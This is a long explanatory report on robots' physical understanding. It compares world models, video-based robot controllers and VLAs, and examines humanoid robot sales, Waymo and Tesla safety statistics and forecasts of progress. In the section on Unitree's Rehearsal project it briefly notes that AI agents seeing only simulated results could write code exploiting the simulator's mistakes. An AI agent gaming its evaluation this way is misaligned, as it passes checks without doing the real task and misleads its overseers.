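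Developers therefore try to collect more varied recordings. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained its π0.7 model on recordings of several kinds of robot in many settings, including failed attempts and unsupervised work, and on videos of people, according to Charlotte Xia and Matt Wong's *具身智能的“大平行理论”会成真吗？* (2026). Failed attempts are useful because they show situations that recordings of perfect grasps leave out, such as a cup slipping.

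Ye and colleagues at Nvidia tested how well two VLAs, an earlier Physical Intelligence model called π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6, handle unfamiliar places and objects. Both had already learned from thousands of hours of robot recordings. Before the test, Nvidia trained them on about 500 more hours from the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels.

The better VLA got an average of 27.4% of the way through familiar kinds of task, such as putting a cup on a coaster. Picking up an unfamiliar cup was a fairly typical challenge in these tasks. On ten new tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it got 16.3% of the way. Versions that began without any robot training made almost no progress on either set.

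The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. They had apparently learned to do this because grasping is so common in robot recordings. If a robot controlled by one of these models picks up a cup when asked, that is therefore weak evidence that it understood the request.

Nvidia ran this comparison to promote a different kind of model, so it may not show π0.5 at its best. Xia and Wong, who invest in technology companies, report that Physical Intelligence once expected world models to generalise much better than VLAs. Its world models did at first, but its VLAs caught up as the company trained them on more data. So the low scores may be due more to the particular training data used than to a permanent limit of learning by imitation.

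Still, today's robots generally seem to struggle with unfamiliar objects. IThome's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理 AI 已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026) says that success rates can approach 100% in a fixed setting after enough training, but fall sharply when someone changes the objects or slightly alters the surroundings. For example, a cup a little taller than the ones in the recordings may need a movement that no operator demonstrated.

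### World models that search for a movement

A robot with a good world model wouldn't need an example of the right movement, because it could "predict the consequences of its own actions", as LeCun says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He is pursuing this idea at AMI Labs. At Meta he helped develop V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues tested on real robot arms (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

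The model learned in two stages. In the first, it trained on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of the picture hidden. One network, the encoder, turned the visible parts into a numerical summary. Another, the predictor, predicted the summary the encoder would have produced for the hidden parts.

V-JEPA 2 didn't have to reproduce the hidden pixels, so unpredictable details didn't matter. If wind blows through a tree, the model can ignore the leaves and predict that the tree will stay where it is. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

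The summary can be larger than the picture. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, while V-JEPA 2's summary of it contains 360,448. The summary is abstract because of what its values describe.

This kind of training fails if the encoder describes every scene with the same numbers, because the predictor would then always be right without the model having learned anything about the scenes. Assran and colleagues prevent this by taking the correct answers from a separate copy of the encoder that changes only slowly, so the model can't reduce its error by changing the answers.

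The second stage taught the model what a robot's movements do. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including failed attempts. Leaving out an extra term for predictions two steps ahead, the training minimised this loss:

loss = (1/T) × Σ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖₁

Here k numbers the frames in a clip, and T is the number of predictions, which is 15 for a four-second clip. The term zₖ₊₁ is the encoder's summary of the next frame, and ẑₖ₊₁ is the predictor's prediction of that summary, based on the frames so far, the gripper's position and the robot's movements. The double bars with a small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If a summary had only two numbers, and the model predicted 3 and 5 when the real values were 2 and 7, the sum would be 1 + 2, or 3.

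To act, the robot needs a picture of the result it should achieve, such as the gripper holding the cup. The encoder turns this picture into a summary, z_goal. A planner then looks for the movements a₁ to a_H that make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖P(a₁, …, a_H; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

P is the predictor, s is the gripper's current position, z is the summary of the current image, and H is the number of movements in the plan. The expression measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. It needs no separate reward for touching the cup or closing the gripper.

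The computer can't check every possible movement, so it samples 800 at random and keeps those with the best predicted results. It then samples 800 more that resemble these, and does this for ten rounds in all. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again. In the main experiments H was 1, so the robot planned only one movement at a time.

Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories absent from the training videos. They compared their model with Octo, a 2024 VLA that they had trained further on the full collection of robot recordings from which their 62 hours came. Each figure below covers 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

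| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These are the developers' own results. Because the model used so little robot data, they support LeCun's view that a machine can learn much of what it needs to know by watching video, before it touches anything. But they don't show that his approach beats VLAs in general, because newer VLAs are much stronger than Octo.

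V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere than at merely grasping it. The difference is only three attempts out of 20, so it may be chance. The researchers also gave the robot three goal pictures for the longer task (the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place) but only one for the grasp.

Those pictures give the robot a lot of help. The easiest way to grip a cup is to put one finger inside the rim, and a picture of the gripper holding the cup that way shows the robot which grip to use. Someone at home with an unfamiliar cup would say "pick up the cup" and have no such picture, so the robot would need another model to turn the words into a suitable goal.

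Planning also takes a long time. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan each movement, so the 18 movements allowed for picking up and placing an object would take almost five minutes. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. It took four minutes per movement, or more than an hour for all 18, and failed to grasp the cup in any of ten attempts.

Longer plans would be even slower. If a robot had ten choices at each step, there would be 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. Small prediction errors also build up as a plan gets longer. The system was sensitive to the camera's position too, because it had to work out from the picture which way the arm would move. The researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

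### Why a convincing video can have the wrong geometry

Video generators also predict what will happen next, but they produce images for people to look at. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded the company World Labs, explains why this matters in World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026). Her essay divides the systems that people call "world models" into three groups according to what they produce:

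- A renderer produces images.
- A simulator produces the state of the world, including the shapes, positions, speeds and physical properties of the objects in it.
- A planner produces actions.

Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it, and World Labs' own RTFM are both renderers in this scheme. Li says such a model has no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. A generated drone shot may show flawless buildings, but they become incoherent if someone tries to drive through the city below.

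One reason is that different solid objects can produce the same picture, and a renderer's training rewards pictures that look right. As long as the camera stays in front of a cup, the video can look right without fixing how thick the cup is or where its handle joins the far side. If the camera circles the cup twice, the handle might appear in a different place each time, even though every frame looks real. A viewer may not notice, but a robot needs to know where the handle is to grip it.

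Li makes the same point about buildings in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*. A renderer could produce a beautiful image of a hospital wing without capturing whether the structure is sound or how people would move through it.

This argument shows that a convincing video need not contain correct geometry, but a video model can still learn some. Aw and colleagues' model, for example, learned to judge depth well by predicting pixels. Li herself expects the three groups to merge. She says a model that understood a cup should be able to draw it from any angle, simulate pushing it and plan how a hand could pick it up.

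She considers simulators the most important of the three, and World Labs has a commercial interest in that view. Its product Marble turns text, images, video or a rough layout into a 3D environment. Marble can represent the environment as "Gaussian splats", which are soft, coloured blobs that together make the scene look right from many angles. It can also represent it as a "collision mesh", a set of surfaces that a physics program uses to detect when objects touch.

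Explicit 3D output can still be wrong. Li warns that generated shapes may have the wrong scale or pass through themselves, which leads to nonsensical physics. Suppose a generated cup looks open but its collision mesh has a lid across the top. A simulated robot could never put a finger inside the rim, so it would learn to avoid the easiest grip.

General Intuition, another start-up, trains its models on video games instead. It worked with the French laboratory Kyutai to build MIRA, a world model trained on 10,000 hours of *Rocket League*, a football game played with cars. ETN, a Finnish electronics publication, reports that MIRA simulates a match for four players at 20 frames a second and responds to their key presses. The company also builds "action models", which choose what to do, and considers them closely related to world models.

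Game recordings can link what players did to what happened next, which most internet video does not do. The company's figures show that MIRA is fast and responsive, but a match between cars is poor evidence of how well it would predict the handling of objects such as cups, because the game doesn't simulate fingers and its physics only has to be good enough to make play fun.

### Video models that move a robot

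Ye and colleagues use a video generator to control a robot directly. Their model, DreamZero, started as a system with 14 billion parameters that had learned to generate video from material on the web. Nvidia then trained it on the same 500 hours of AgiBot recordings that it gave to the VLAs. It splits the problem of choosing a movement into two parts:

p(video, movements | past) = p(video | past) × p(movements | past, video)

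The "past" includes the camera footage so far, the instruction and the robot's position. The first factor on the right is the probability of a particular future video, such as one in which the gripper closes around the cup. The second is the probability of particular movements given that video. A single network learns both together.

When someone asks a robot for the cup, DreamZero generates a short video of the robot reaching for it, along with the matching movements. Each batch of movements lasts 1.6 seconds. Before the model continues, the software replaces the generated frames with real ones from the cameras, so an error in one clip doesn't carry over into the next.

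The AgiBot recordings came from 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. A typical recording lasts more than four minutes and contains about 42 small tasks. Nvidia deliberately chose variety, whereas developers of VLAs often collect many repetitions of the same task. It also trained a separate version of DreamZero for Franka arms on a public collection of recordings.

| Test in new places with new objects | DreamZero | Best VLA |
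|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks: average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks: average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks: average progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, new tasks: fully completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Nvidia developed DreamZero and ran these tests, though it has published the model so that others can check it. The bottom two rows show how much partial credit matters. A robot that grips a cup and then drops it may earn partial credit even though it failed the task. On new tasks with the Franka arm, DreamZero got about halfway through on average but finished only nine of 40 attempts, compared with five for the best VLA.

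Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the video it generated. If the video shows the fingers closing beside the cup, the robot closes them there. Ye and colleagues find this encouraging, because a better video model should lead directly to a better robot. That will be true only if the video becomes more physically accurate, and companies that sell video generators have more reason to improve how their videos look.

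DreamZero's advantage was also smaller when all the models had been trained on a particular job. After training on 33 hours of shirt-folding recordings, or 40 hours of table clearing, it performed about as well as the best VLAs, and it did clearly better only at packing fruit. Video prediction seems to help most with unfamiliar tasks, where a robot has no close example to imitate.

Robots can also learn from videos of people or other robots, even when the videos include no record of motor movements. Using 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of another robot, improved DreamZero's performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. A person's hand has different joints from a gripper, but a cup rises when either one lifts it.

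This prediction takes a lot of computing. The first version of the model needed 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Nvidia cut this to 0.15 seconds with its newest chips and many software changes, so the model can now update its plan about seven times a second.

### From a simulated cup to a real one

A robot can practise in simulation without breaking anything, even if it drops a million cups. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition points out that nobody can teach a real car to avoid crashes by repeatedly driving it into a wall. But a skill that works in simulation may fail with a real cup, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

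Friction is a simple example. When two fingers press on opposite sides of a cup, the smallest force that each must apply to hold it is

F = mg/(2μ)

where m is the cup's mass, g is the strength of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. For a 300-gram cup with μ = 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ is only 0.3, the minimum is 4.9. A robot that learned in a simulator with dry cups to press with 4 newtons would drop the wet one.

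Engineers can vary the friction in the simulator so that the robot learns a grip that works for all the cups it meets there. It might learn to press with 6 newtons every time, which would hold the wet cup but could crush a paper one. To do better, the robot has to sense that the real cup is slipping or bending and adjust its grip. Wang says today's models make this kind of correction badly.

More realistic simulation takes a lot of computation, especially when rigid objects, cloth and liquids interact. Li says simulating these interactions takes orders of magnitude more computation than simulating one kind of material. A cup half full of coffee is therefore much harder to simulate than an empty one.

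Unitree wants AI to do most of the work of moving skills from simulation to real robots. In its Unitree Rehearsal project, AI agents look for research papers, write control code, and test and train it in simulation. The best results then go to real robots. A separate system scores the outcomes, with human help when necessary, and the agents use the scores in the next round. Wang says people need only give an occasional push or some feedback.

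The real-robot stage is essential because an agent that saw only simulated results could write code that exploits the simulator's mistakes. Xataka rightly treats the project as a proof of concept, since Unitree has not yet shown how efficient the project is or how well the resulting skills work in the real world.

### Mixing the methods

Developers can combine methods. Google and the robot maker Figure use a language model to plan and a VLA to move, according to Sharrock and colleagues. A slow model can work out which cup "the one I used this morning" refers to, while a fast one controls the fingers. Xia and Wong mention control loops that run 200 times a second, which is far too fast for a large model that reasons before every movement.

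Separating the planner from the controller can lose useful details. An instruction such as "grasp the cup" may leave out that the cup is hot or nearly full. A single network could pass on such details without putting them into words, and its developers could train planning and movement together. This is one reason Nvidia built DreamZero as one model.

Nobody can yet say which method handles an unfamiliar cup best. V-JEPA 2's 65% is the share of grasps that succeeded when the robot was given a goal picture, while DreamZero's 62.2% is average progress over ten tasks with spoken or written instructions, on a different robot. A fair comparison would give every system the same cups, robot hand and instructions. RoboArena, which began in 2025, comes fairly close because its evaluators compare two systems on the same task without knowing which is which. But it works with only one robot set-up and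 covers few tasks, and Xia and Wong report that its rankings are still changing considerably.

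## How well do robots and driverless cars work outside the laboratory?

Judging by crash records and sales figures, driverless cars are far ahead of humanoid robots in ordinary use. Waymo's taxis give more than 500,000 paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel, and they crash much less often than human drivers do. Humanoid robots are selling quickly, but in 2025 most went to shows, classrooms and data collection.

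News about robots often mixes four kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions:

- **Shipment:** somebody bought the machine.
- **Demonstration:** it did the task at least once.
- **Supervised trial:** it does the task with a person ready to step in.
- **Unsupervised work:** it does the task when nobody on the spot can rescue it.

### Where the humanoid robots go

The market research firm IDC counted more than 18,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, and over 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to Global Times. If the same share applies to shipments, about 2,700 robots went to all other uses, including factory work. Companies installed 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024, about 200 times that number.

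The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has a lower count for 2025, about 7,000. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains that the IFR includes only robots sold for industrial and professional service use, so its figure excludes those sold for home use. Many of the 7,000 were not doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data. Carmakers were among the first to try humanoids, but Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, says their pilots involve "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots.

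Sales have grown since then. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The Chinese company AgiBot alone shipped over 8,600. These totals don't show whether buyers now use the robots differently. Unitree would benefit from sounding more optimistic, but it has warned investors that the industry is still in the early stages of commercialisation.

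People can easily mistake data collection for useful work. For example, a robot may fold shirts all day while a person controls its arms to produce training data. This is not evidence that the robot's software can fold a shirt.

### From one good video to a day's work

Suppose that clearing a dinner table takes a robot 50 steps, such as gripping a glass or opening the dishwasher. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct a mistake, it finishes about 61% of its attempts (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 95%. The accompanying table applies this calculation to a film crew that wants one perfect take and a household that wants ten dinner tables cleared a day.

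| Reliability of each step | Chance of clearing the table | Takes needed for a 90% chance of one perfect video | Failures at ten tables a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 29 | About nine a day |
| 99% | 61% | 3 | About four a day |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1 | About one every two days |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 1 | About one every 20 days |

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time fails at more than nine in ten of the tables it tries to clear, but a crew could probably film a perfect attempt within a day or two. To fail only once every 20 days, the robot would have to make 500 times fewer mistakes per step, which would take nine years if engineers halved its error rate every year. A genuine video can therefore appear long before a useful product.

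These figures improve a great deal if the robot can recover from its errors. If a robot that gets 99% of steps right also notices and repairs nine out of ten slips, only one step in 1,000 ends in failure, and its chance of clearing the table rises from 61% to 95%. Improving a robot's ability to recover may be easier than making every movement perfect.

A robot can recover from a mistake by trying again only if it notices the mistake and the mistake is reversible. It can try again after missing a glass, but not after breaking one. Trying again also achieves little if the attempts fail for the same reason, such as the robot misjudging how far away a transparent glass is.

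When a robot can't recover, a person can rescue it, and the cost of those rescues largely determines whether the robot is useful. For example, a warehouse robot might move 60 boxes an hour and need five minutes of a person's time whenever it gets stuck. If it gets stuck on one box in five, it needs a full-time attendant. If it gets stuck on one box in 60, one person could look after as many as 12 robots. Footage of the robot moving boxes might look the same in both cases. Judging a factory or warehouse trial therefore requires knowing the task, the robot's speed, the number of interventions and the amount of remote control.

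### The six levels of automated driving

Driverless cars have had much longer than humanoid robots to get from demonstrations to useful work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides automated driving into six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest of the driving |
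| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions a human could manage | Nothing |

The levels describe who is responsible for the driving and where, and a higher level doesn't guarantee better driving. A shuttle that circles one car park without a driver could be level 4 and still drive badly. Waymo's taxis are level 4, as are Tesla's when they run without an employee in charge. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla sells to car owners, is level 2. Nobody has built a level-5 car, as Yann LeCun pointed out in his reply to Elon Musk.

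Crash records from level 2 systems can't show how well a car would drive alone, because the person at the wheel prevents some of the crashes. Tesla compares its supervised driving with an average for all American drivers, which it calculates from government data. Even if that average is a fair standard, a good result would be partly due to the drivers.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week between April and June 2026, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026). It now operates in 15 American metropolitan areas. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, a tenth of its current number.

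All of these services operate only within set areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in an area of at least 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, and about 100 cars in 130 square kilometres of Dallas. Waymo keeps expanding these areas, and in October it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five regions (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). Weather can also stop the service. Waymo suspended rides in San Antonio for five months after its cars got stuck on flooded roads.

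Waymo publishes a comparison of its driverless taxis with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo takes the human crash rates from police records in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and adjusts the rates for the streets where its taxis drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
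|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 Waymo would have expected from human drivers. The difference is far too large to be luck, but three crashes are too few to conclude much about deaths alone.

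The benchmarks involve some judgement. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

An earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers covered 56 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Peer review is a check on the method, but the study still came from Waymo.

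The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. According to IIHS figures published by Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, or about 4.1 per million. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

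The IIHS results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because it comes from about 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would average about two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

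San Francisco is more puzzling, since Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Unlike Waymo's figure, the IIHS figure includes minor crashes in which nobody was hurt. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for human drivers to the particular streets its taxis use. That benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so readers have to trust the adjustment more there than elsewhere.

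The gap between Waymo's taxis and human drivers also varies by type of crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while its taxis had 15. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88. Careful driving can keep a car from pulling out in front of someone, but it does less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind. A researcher on the IIHS study told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's cars "have never run off the road into trees", as people sometimes do.

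In February, before the IIHS results came out, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver, as Fortune (2026) reported. The studies measure crashes per mile rather than per trip, which matters because taxis also drive empty to reach their passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If half its miles everywhere were empty, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger on board, still about a third of the human benchmark.

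### Tesla's record

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor safety, and removed these employees from its Austin taxis in January 2026. By the end of October, it was operating in six metropolitan areas. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* says Tesla's service zones cover only parts of these cities, and that the cars mainly use low-speed routes and mostly avoid highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people still drive the cars.

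Tesla drove 558,000 miles across the country in its best week, about a seventh of Waymo's average. Musk claimed in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin in a week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert notes that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week in one city with Waymo's average there from the spring. By mid-November, Tesla also had more driverless vehicles registered in Texas than Waymo, 1,507 to 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* points out that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Registrations, like shipments of humanoid robots, don't show how many of the machines are in use.

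Tesla's safety report covers 3.1 million miles without a monitor, up to 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* sets out its claims beside the company's own estimates for human drivers:

| Type of collision | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla's estimate for humans over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0 | 9.1 |
| Airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck | 0 | 0.52 |

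If human drivers would have averaged 9.1 injury collisions, the chance of them having none is about one in 9,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the first zero, but the counting rules might explain it. Tesla counts an injury only if its car made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone from one of the other two vehicles went to hospital. Waymo would include an injury crash like this in its own count. A fair estimate for human drivers would also have to be for the slow streets that Tesla's taxis use.

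The third zero is almost worthless as evidence, because human drivers would average only about half a collision over the same distance and would have none about 59% of the time. Waymo has driven nearly 90 times as far, so its figures for pedestrians and cyclists are much stronger evidence.

Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis, when they still had safety monitors on board, had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. Tesla says that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate about four times as high. Against a government estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles, it is more than eight times as high. Both comparisons are unfair to the robotaxis, because companies must report even the slightest contact and human drivers often don't.

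Later filings support this reservation. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* covers 43 Tesla robotaxi reports to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour. The highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*. Tesla's test cars have crashed at higher speeds with a person at the wheel, including once at 53 miles an hour in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld its descriptions of these crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong.

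Tesla's taxis may turn out to be as safe as Waymo's, but outsiders can't yet confirm this because the taxis have driven too few miles and Tesla measures those miles too favourably.

### What a good driver needs to know

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles with few serious crashes. This is strong evidence that a machine can perceive a changing street, predict what other people will do and respond in time, although the cars have considerable help.

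Waymo's cars rely partly on maps, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that they travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The maps show where the lanes and kerbs are in advance, so the cars need less of the three-dimensional reasoning that is difficult for language models. Waymo's cars can't yet drive in a city that is new to them, as a person can. But the company opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on a single day in September, so much of what it has learned evidently carries over from one city to the next.

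Remote operators can also help driverless cars. Tesla's crash count includes cases in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog critical of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports and questions whether the service is truly level 4. Crash rates can't settle that question, because crashes that operators prevent don't appear in the records. To settle it, companies would have to publish how often their staff help and how many trips would have failed without them.

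Some of the cars' mistakes concern the shape of the ground. In August a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi, drove into a large pothole full of water with a safety monitor on board. In September another, carrying a passenger, drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a kerb. The flooded roads in San Antonio posed a similar problem because water looks much the same whether it is five centimetres deep or fifty. People misjudge the depth too, but they can look for a half-covered kerb or watch how far another car's wheels sink.

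Driving also requires very few kinds of action. A car controls its steering and speed, while a human-like hand has a dozen or more joints. Good driving avoids contact with other objects, so a car can predict traffic very accurately without knowing how hard it can squeeze a paper cup or whether a wet plate will slip. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University told the Associated Press that picking up a coffee mug involves "the physical interaction of the contact with the cup" as well as the cup's shape and the motion of the hand.

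A driverless car that can't handle a situation can usually slow to a stop and wait for help, so its errors are easier to contain than those of a robot lifting a pan of hot soup. The robot can't safely let go, and it may spill the soup if it stops too suddenly.

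## Will physical understanding advance quickly?

A robot carrying hot soup across an unfamiliar kitchen has to see the step in the doorway, predict that a jolt will spill the soup, and slow down in time. These abilities need different data and different tests, so one may improve much faster than another. "AI will soon understand the physical world" is therefore at least three forecasts, and each needs a definite result and a date before anyone can check it. The table uses the end of 2028 because several robot makers expect a breakthrough around then.

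| Ability | A checkable forecast for the end of 2028 | A recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A general-purpose model answers questions about directions in a filmed room as well as people do (about 96% right) | 56% for Gemini 3 Pro on corrected questions |
| Prediction | A model that sees an unfamiliar object and a planned movement can predict whether the object will slip, tip or break | Close to 100% on most types of question in a simple physics test |
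| Action | A robot completes 80% of tasks in 80% of homes that are new to it, following spoken or written instructions | Nvidia's DreamZero got 40% of the way through new tasks on average |

### Wang's moving date

Robot makers talk mostly about what robots can do. According to Global Times, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing says robots will reach their "ChatGPT moment" when they can complete roughly 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, guided only by voice or text.

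That would be a big advance in research, but it is a low standard for a household product. If a robot failed at everything in the remaining settings, it would complete only 64% of its tasks overall. Even in a home where it succeeded at 80% of chores, it would complete five in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

Wang has changed his estimate several times:

| When he spoke | His estimate | Implied date |
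|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Whoever did it within one to two years would lead the world | Late 2026 to late 2027 |
| July 2026 | Two to three years at the earliest | 2028 or later |
| 20 August 2026 | Two to three years at best, five to ten at the latest | 2028 to 2036 |
| 12 October 2026 | One to two years | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| 22 October 2026 | Next year at the earliest, and probably within three years | 2027 to 2029 |

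The first estimate comes from Anue's *具身智能即將爆發！* (2025) and the second from IThome. Reuters' *Humanoid robots nearing ChatGPT moment as physical AI advances* gives the August range. The October estimates appear in Feng's *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption* and in Lianhe Zaobao.

In November 2025, Wang described an example of the goal, a humanoid that in a year's time could walk into the conference hall and fetch someone a glass of water without any training for that place. A year later, Unitree showed recordings at a Shanghai trade fair but gave no live demonstration.

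His optimism in October came from OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September. TechRadar quotes him as saying that a GPT-7 released next year "could directly crack the problems of embodied intelligence". An impressive new model is a reasonable basis for changing a forecast, but his forecast now depends on a product that another company has yet to make.

Wang has an obvious incentive to be optimistic. Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading, 19 August, and by October they cost 388 times earnings per share, compared with an industry average of about 40, according to Global Times. But that incentive doesn't explain the changes in his estimate very well, because he gave his most cautious one the day after the shares began trading.

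### Other forecasts

Other Chinese robot makers give similar dates. Wang He, the founder of Galbot, told Reuters he expects the breakthrough by 2028 and defines it as robots doing 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without specialised training. Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of ACE Robotics, expects it by the end of 2027. But he adds in Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) that broad commercial use would probably take another four to five years, until 2031 or 2032.

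The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that fewer than 20 companies will be using humanoid robots in production for manufacturing and supply chains by 2028, mostly in tightly controlled places. It cites poor dexterity, short battery life and a price several times that of task-specific robots.

Gartner is much more optimistic about other robots. In April, it forecast that companies will design half of all new warehouses in developed countries around robots by 2030, with human workers optional. The two predictions are compatible because a wheeled machine with a telescopic arm can move boxes without legs or fingers. ETN reports that Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition similarly expects thousands of kinds of robots for narrowly defined tasks in the near future.

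Gartner's and Wang Xingxing's forecasts could both come true. A robot might pass his 80% test in 2028 and still be too slow, expensive or unreliable for a factory manager to buy.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic about robot hands. In a list of ten-year forecasts on his website, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

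The sceptics have commercial interests too. Brooks' company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that data alone will soon produce a general-purpose robot, and he co-founded a company that makes package-sorting machines. These forecasts all come from individuals or single firms, so they don't show what most roboticists believe.

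### Does more data reliably make better robots?

Language models improved predictably as developers gave them more data and computing power. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) presents evidence that robot models do the same. The company pretrained its model (gave it broad initial training) on different amounts of data, then adapted each version to 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining reduced the error on all of them, following this formula:

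L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D_c and α are constants that the company fits to each task. The constant α determines how quickly the error falls as data increases. If α were 0.2, ten times as much data would reduce the error by 37%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much. If α were 0.1, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data, so progress can be predictable but slow.

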